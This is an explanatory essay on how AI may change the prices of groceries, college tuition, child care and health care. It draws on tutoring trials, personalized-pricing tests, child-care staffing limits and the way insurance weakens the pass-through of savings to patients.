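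Farmers may also keep savings for a while. Dalheimer and Foster explain that this year's higher fuel and fertiliser costs came out of farmers' incomes, because the crop was already in the ground and its price depended on supply and demand. By the same reasoning, a farmer who spends less on herbicide sells corn at the same market price and earns more. Shoppers gain only when farmers respond by growing more and the price of corn falls.

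### Whether two shoppers pay the same price

AI can also change how much stores charge each customer. Bharwani and colleagues argue that AI is expanding "surveillance-based pricing", in which companies set prices using personal data such as location or past purchases. People often confuse this practice with price changes that apply to every shopper, such as evening discounts on bread, and with experiments that randomly show shoppers different prices.

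Personal prices can help or hurt shoppers. Suppose a jar of sauce costs a store $2, and one shopper would pay up to $5 for it while another would pay up to $3. With a single price, the store earns the most by charging $5, and the second shopper doesn't buy the sauce. With personal prices, it can charge $5 and $3, so the second shopper buys it too. Now suppose the second shopper would pay up to $4. The best single price for the store is then $4, and personal pricing raises the first shopper's price to $5 without helping the second. In both cases the store earns more with personal prices.

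The largest public test of online grocery prices took place in 2025. Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the media organisation More Perfect Union had 437 volunteers in four cities check the prices of identical items from the same stores at the same time on Instacart, a grocery delivery service. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23 percent above the lowest. Total basket prices varied by about 7 percent. The testers estimated that these differences could cost a family of four $1,200 a year.

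The $1,200 estimate looks too high because it assumes a large grocery budget and a family that always gets the highest prices. For the average household, 7 percent of grocery spending is about $450, and a shopper who got high prices one week and low prices the next would pay little extra over the year. Instacart replied that the prices came from short, random tests, which it ran for retailers without using personal data. The volunteers' results don't contradict that, since random prices would produce similar differences. But shoppers couldn't tell they were in an experiment, and Instacart ended the tests in December 2025.

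Economists have also looked for sudden price increases in physical stores that use digital shelf labels, which let a chain change prices instantly. Ioannis Stamatopoulos, Robert Bray and Sanders studied a US grocery chain before and after it installed the labels and found that temporary price increases were extremely rare in both periods. This result may not hold at other chains, and a store could still offer different customers different coupons through its app.

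Since November 2025, New York has required companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, but it doesn't ban the practice. Lawmakers in several other states have proposed bans, some aimed specifically at food.

Disclosure of personalized pricing may matter more as AI lowers grocers' costs. A store that must post one price has to lower it for everyone to keep its most price-conscious customers. With personalized prices, it could pass the savings on only to shoppers who would otherwise leave, but not to people with no car or no time to compare prices. AI tools that compare prices for shoppers would make this harder if stores give them access to prices.

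### How soon shoppers might notice

A $100 basket of groceries now takes the average worker about 158 minutes to earn. If grocery prices keep rising at their usual 2.6 percent a year and pay at its recent 3.2 percent, the same basket would take about 153 minutes in five years, or about 149 minutes with the software saving. AI would probably make groceries more affordable by letting prices rise a little more slowly than pay, but the bill would not get smaller.

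Few shoppers would notice a change in grocery prices of about half a percent a year. USDA's forecast for 2027 runs from a 5.0 percent fall to a 9.2 percent rise, a range many times wider than AI's likely effect that year. Economists could detect the effect sooner by comparing chains that adopt the same tools at different times.

Restaurant meals will probably change more slowly. Pay makes up 59.1 cents of each dollar spent on food away from home, compared with 47.1 cents for groceries, according to USDA's *Food Dollar* (2026), and most of that pay goes to people who cook, serve and clean. Restaurant prices rose 3.8 percent in 2025, while grocery prices rose 2.3 percent, much as the Baumol effect predicts.

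Altman's bet that food will be cheaper within a decade is reasonable if he means cheaper relative to pay. For shelf prices to be lower in 2035 than in 2026, savings would have to offset nine years of ordinary increases, or about 21 percent of the price. Free robots would save less than that in the example above, so lower shelf prices would require far more capable robots, much better crops, or both.

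## Education, child care and health care

Most of the cost of a college course or a doctor's visit is for the time of the people who provide it. AI can already do some of their work, such as explaining algebra or writing up a patient's notes. But rules and habits often fix how many people must take part, and then the price changes little even if the software is very good.

| Service | What the buyer pays for | What fixes the labour |
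|---|---|---|
| College | Teaching, and a degree that employers recognise | Required credits and accreditation |
| Child care | An adult watching the child | A legal limit on children per worker |
| Health care | Treatment, and the paperwork that gets it paid for | Licensing, and prices that insurers and the government set |

### What college costs

A college's published price is the tuition it advertises, and its net price is what a student pays after grants. Ma, Warner and Edwards (2026), in *Trends in College Pricing and Student Aid 2026*, give these average published prices in today's dollars:

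| Type of college | 1996–97 | 2026–27 | Change since 2016–17 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public two-year, local students | $3,120 | $4,210 | −12 |
| Public four-year, in-state students | $6,320 | $12,290 | −8 |
| Private nonprofit four-year | $27,530 | $46,350 | 0 |

Public colleges are still much more expensive than they were thirty years ago, but they have been getting cheaper for a decade. Net prices seem to have fallen further. Many students pay far less than the listed tuition (Barnum 2026, *The surprising truth about those soaring college tuition prices*). Net tuition at public colleges has fallen 48 percent in real terms since 2012, according to *Why Colleges Can't Just Cut Costs* (Farrington 2026).

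AI can't have caused much of the fall, which began long before colleges had chatbots. Grants and state subsidies lower what students pay but not the cost of teaching, and taxpayers or donors cover the difference.

Many students still can't afford college. Sanchez (2026) reports in *NCAN Data Finds College Becoming Even Less Affordable* that in 2023–24 a public four-year college cost students an average of $1,801 more than they could cover, even with grants and federal loans. Living costs help explain why college can remain unaffordable while tuition falls. Ma and colleagues put the full yearly budget of an in-state student at a public four-year college at $32,030, of which tuition is 38 percent. Much of the rest is housing and food, so students in expensive cities face the same high rents as other residents.

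### Why cheap learning doesn't make a cheap degree

Suppose a student teaches herself statistics with a chatbot. Her university charges $12,290 for a year of 30 credits, so a three-credit statistics course costs $1,229. If her degree requires the course, she still has to enrol and pay. This difference between learning a subject and earning a credential underlies Cowen's forecast that students will keep paying for credentials even as learning gets cheaper.

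Some colleges let students earn credit by passing an exam, such as the College Board's CLEP tests, which cost about $100. A student whose university accepts one and charges by the credit can save more than $1,100. Low-cost learning can therefore already lower the price of a degree, but many colleges limit how many credits students can earn this way, and they have a financial reason to, because they lose tuition on every exam they accept.

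Accreditation also protects instructors' jobs. The federal government gives grants and loans only to students at accredited colleges, and it expects online courses to include regular, substantive contact with an instructor. A college that replaced its instructors with software would put its students' aid at risk.

The best-known case of technology lowering the price of a degree is Georgia Tech's online master's in computer science, offered since 2014 for about $7,000, a fraction of the on-campus price. The savings came mostly from recorded lectures and very large classes. One course added an AI teaching assistant in 2016, after the university had set the low price. An accredited university can evidently sell a cheap degree if it chooses to, and AI should make large classes easier to run.

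### Whether an AI tutor can replace a human one

AI competes most directly with paid teachers in private tutoring. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested 2,383 people on questions like those in the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. Between two tests, each student spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. Students with AI tutors gained about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or roughly two extra correct answers out of 27, and students with human tutors gained about as much. The human tutors cost $75 an hour, while the cheapest AI tutor cost 7 cents a session.

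Northcutt and colleagues could establish the tie for maths but not for the verbal section. They also excluded students who made little effort, so the result mainly shows what an AI tutor can do for students who want to learn.

Many students in ordinary schools don't use AI tutors. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where randomly chosen grades practised maths on Khan Academy with its AI tutor during remedial sessions. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 52nd or 53rd percentile. Khan Academy without the tutor seems to produce similar gains. The median student wrote to the tutor in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

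The program cost about $15 per student a year, or about $2 for each hundredth of a standard deviation that scores rose. Intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student and raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. If it costs $3,000, each hundredth costs $100. The software replaced worksheets and other programs, but a teacher or specialist still ran every session, with four to eight students in the group, and the $15 does not include that person's pay.

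The most alarming trial of an AI tutor, at the University of Maryland, is weak evidence that such tutors do harm. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, gave 15 of 30 instructors an AI tutor for their courses. Final grades in those instructors' sections were 0.37 standard deviations lower than in other sections of the same course. But only about 15 percent of the students with access ever used the tutor, as Bartanen (2026) notes in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* If those students accounted for the whole drop, they would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to take an average student almost to the bottom of the class. More likely, the two groups of instructors differed in some other way, such as how strictly they graded, which can easily happen by chance with 15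 in each group. The trial is better evidence that students ignore a tutor that isn't built into the course.

In a larger trial, by contrast, AI tools raised scores on supervised exams by 0.32 standard deviations (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*). Instructors designed the tools themselves, such as coaches that ask questions and simulated clients for students to interview. The classes were mostly in statistics, data analysis and similar subjects, so the result may not apply to history or nursing.

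Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations after only eight weeks in Sierra Leone, where teachers planned the lessons, put students in pairs with the company's AI tutor and led a class discussion afterwards. About 69 percent of students reached the 12 hours of use that Google had asked for, and students who were already good at maths gained most. The plausible range for the gain is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Qualified teachers are also scarce in Sierra Leone, so the result is a poor guide to savings in American schools.

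Student use also depended on the teacher in Arizona, where teachers assigned problems on Goblins, an AI maths site. Half of 6,000 middle schoolers did at least two problems a week, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). A common rule of thumb is that only 5 percent of students use educational software as intended. The heavier users scored higher, but they may just have been more motivated.

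In these trials, AI tutors work best when a teacher organises their use, so a school that wants the learning gains still has to pay the teacher. The direct savings go to families who would otherwise have hired a tutor. Thirty hours of tutoring a year at $75 an hour costs $2,250, and software could replace most of those hours for a motivated teenager.

### One carer and four babies

State licensing rules set the minimum amount of labour in child care by limiting how many children one worker may look after. The limits are strictest for babies. Many states allow about four infants per worker, but ten or more four-year-olds. Most centres already operate at the minimum staffing their licence requires, according to *Building an affordable economy*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

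Suppose a carer costs $18 an hour including payroll taxes, and each group needs one carer for nine hours a day, 250 days a year. That comes to $40,500, which the families in the group share. The other figures in the table are also illustrative.

| Age group | Children per carer | Carer's pay per child | Office work | Rent, food, insurance | Yearly price | Saving if AI halves office work (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
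| Infants | 4 | $10,125 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $14,125 | 3.5 |
| Toddlers | 6 | $6,750 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $10,750 | 4.7 |
| Four-year-olds | 10 | $4,050 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $8,050 | 6.2 |

Office work here means billing, enrolment, staff schedules and reports to the state. Halving it would save each family $500 a year, or about $10 a week. For a family with an infant, a 5 percent raise for the carer would cancel that saving. Pay has recently grown 3.2 percent a year, and at that rate it would rise 5 percent in about a year and a half. If AI raises pay in other industries, the Baumol effect makes such raises more likely.

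One year of infant care, two of toddler care and two of preschool would cost $51,725 in this example, and the software would save $2,500 of that. SIEPR cites a median cost of $44,000 for the same five years, and more than $100,000 in the most expensive counties.

Letting each worker look after a fifth infant would save $2,025 per child a year, four times as much as the software. The economists Diana Thomas and Devon Gorry estimated in 2015 that one more infant per worker lowers prices by 9 to 20 percent, and the 14 percent saving in this example falls within that range. But the limit exists partly because one adult can feed, comfort or evacuate only so many babies, and cameras and software that logs naps don't raise that number.

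SIEPR concludes that only government subsidies or public provision can make child care much more affordable. The Niskanen Center objects that tax credits for child care raise its total cost and shift that cost to the government. It hopes instead for new arrangements, and notes that families have moved between smaller and larger child-care groups before. Neither proposal depends on AI. Long waiting lists suggest that new subsidies would raise prices at first, but higher prices would let centres pay more and hire more carers, so the increase need not last.

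### Paperwork in health care

Health care has much more office work to cut. Estimates of administration's share of US health spending mostly range from 15 to 30 percent, depending on what they count. Nikhil Sahni, David Cutler and two colleagues put administrative spending at about $950 billion in 2019, or a quarter of the total. In 2023 Sahni, Cutler and two other co-authors estimated that wider use of existing AI could cut health spending by 5 to 10 percent within five years. The average household spends about $6,470 a year on health, so it would save roughly $320 to $650 a year if its spending fell by the same percentage.

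AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the notes, are the most common AI tool for doctors. In a 2025 trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, 238 physicians used one of two scribes or neither. One scribe cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5 percent compared with doctors who had none, and the other made no clear difference. At that rate, a doctor who spends two hours a day on notes would save about 11 minutes. That may make the job more pleasant, but it is too little to let a clinic employ noticeably fewer doctors.

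A scribe's fuller notes can also raise the bill. Medicare pays roughly $90 for a simple follow-up visit and $130 for a more complex one, and the notes have to justify the higher charge. If fuller notes move one visit in ten from the lower rate to the higher one, the average payment rises from $90 to $94 for the same care. Some of that increase is fair, because hurried doctors often leave work they have done out of their notes. At the University of California, San Francisco, researchers linked scribes to roughly $3,000 a year in extra billing per physician, partly because the doctors saw more patients.

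Private insurers that run Medicare plans have a similar incentive, since the government pays them more for patients with more recorded diagnoses. Medicare's official advisory commission estimated that the plans' heavier recording of diagnoses added about $40 billion to the program's costs in 2025. Software that searches old records for missed diagnoses could add to that. Insurers can also use AI to reject claims, and hospitals can use it to write appeals. Each letter then costs less to write, but the two sides may send many more of them, and either would risk losing money by stopping.

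### Why insurance weakens pass-through

Suppose AI saves a clinic $10 on a $130 visit. An insured patient pays the same $30 even if the clinic cuts its price, so a cut would attract few extra patients. The saving reaches her only if the insurer negotiates a lower price, then lowers the premium it charges her employer, and the employer passes that on through higher pay or a smaller payroll deduction. If 70 percent of the saving is passed on at each step, she gets $3.43 of the $10. At that rate, the household saving of $320 to $650 falls to between $110 and $220.

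Laser eye surgery shows how prices can behave without insurance. Patients usually pay for it themselves and compare prices. Its dollar price is roughly the same as it was 20 years ago, so it has become much cheaper relative to pay. But it is a planned operation that people can postpone, and few patients can compare prices when they need emergency care such as stroke treatment.

Insurers' own savings may not lower premiums, for a different reason. Federal law requires insurers to spend at least 80 or 85 percent of premiums on care, depending on the type of plan, so a large employer's insurer can keep up to 15 percent for its costs and profit. If its office costs fall, it can keep the savings as profit within that limit unless a rival undercuts it. Lower medical bills reduce the amount it may keep.

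Hospitals often have the bargaining power to refuse lower prices. SIEPR blames two decades of hospital mergers for higher costs and less choice. According to Niskanen, the government sometimes pays more for the same appointment at one location than at another, which gives providers a reason to send patients to the more expensive one.

The government can also capture savings directly because it sets Medicare's prices. In 2026, Medicare began cutting the part of its fees that pays for doctors' work by 2.5 percent for most procedures, on the assumption that doctors get more efficient over time. Ordinary office visits are exempt, although AI scribes save the most time there.

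Even if each treatment gets cheaper, total spending can rise, as Cowen expects. If AI cuts the price of a scan from $100 to $80 and doctors order 50 percent more scans, spending on scans rises by 20 percent. A treatment that extends life can raise spending more. A patient who would have died after a year of care costing $60,000 might live ten more years on a drug that costs $20,000 a year, for a total of $200,000. Insurers would spread the extra cost over everyone's premiums.

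### If the rules change

Licensing rules can change, and AI may strengthen the case for loosening them by helping less-trained staff do more. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which a language model gave human tutors suggestions as they worked. Their students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the least experienced tutors improved most.

More than half of the states have already tested part of this idea without AI by letting nurse practitioners, who train for fewer years than doctors, work independently. Morris Kleiner and colleagues found that stricter limits on nurse practitioners raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3 to 16 percent. Medicare pays nurse practitioners 85 percent of a doctor's fee. If a third of doctors' visits moved to them at that rate, spending on doctors' services would fall by about 5 percent. Those services make up about a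 fifth of health spending, so total health spending would fall by only about 1 percent.

Letting software do the whole task could save more. In January 2026, Utah began a trial that lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew certain common prescriptions without a doctor, for about $4. That is far less than the price of an appointment for someone who would otherwise pay for one. Renewals are among the easiest decisions in medicine because a doctor has already chosen the drug. Extending this to diagnosis would require someone to accept liability for mistakes, and doctors' associations have strong reasons to oppose it.

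Colleges may change sooner. Some accreditors now allow bachelor's degrees of about 90 credits instead of the usual 120, which would save an in-state student at a public university roughly $12,290 in tuition, plus a year of living costs. AI tutoring could support this change if it helped students learn the same material in less time. Employers would still have to value the shorter degree as much as the longer one.
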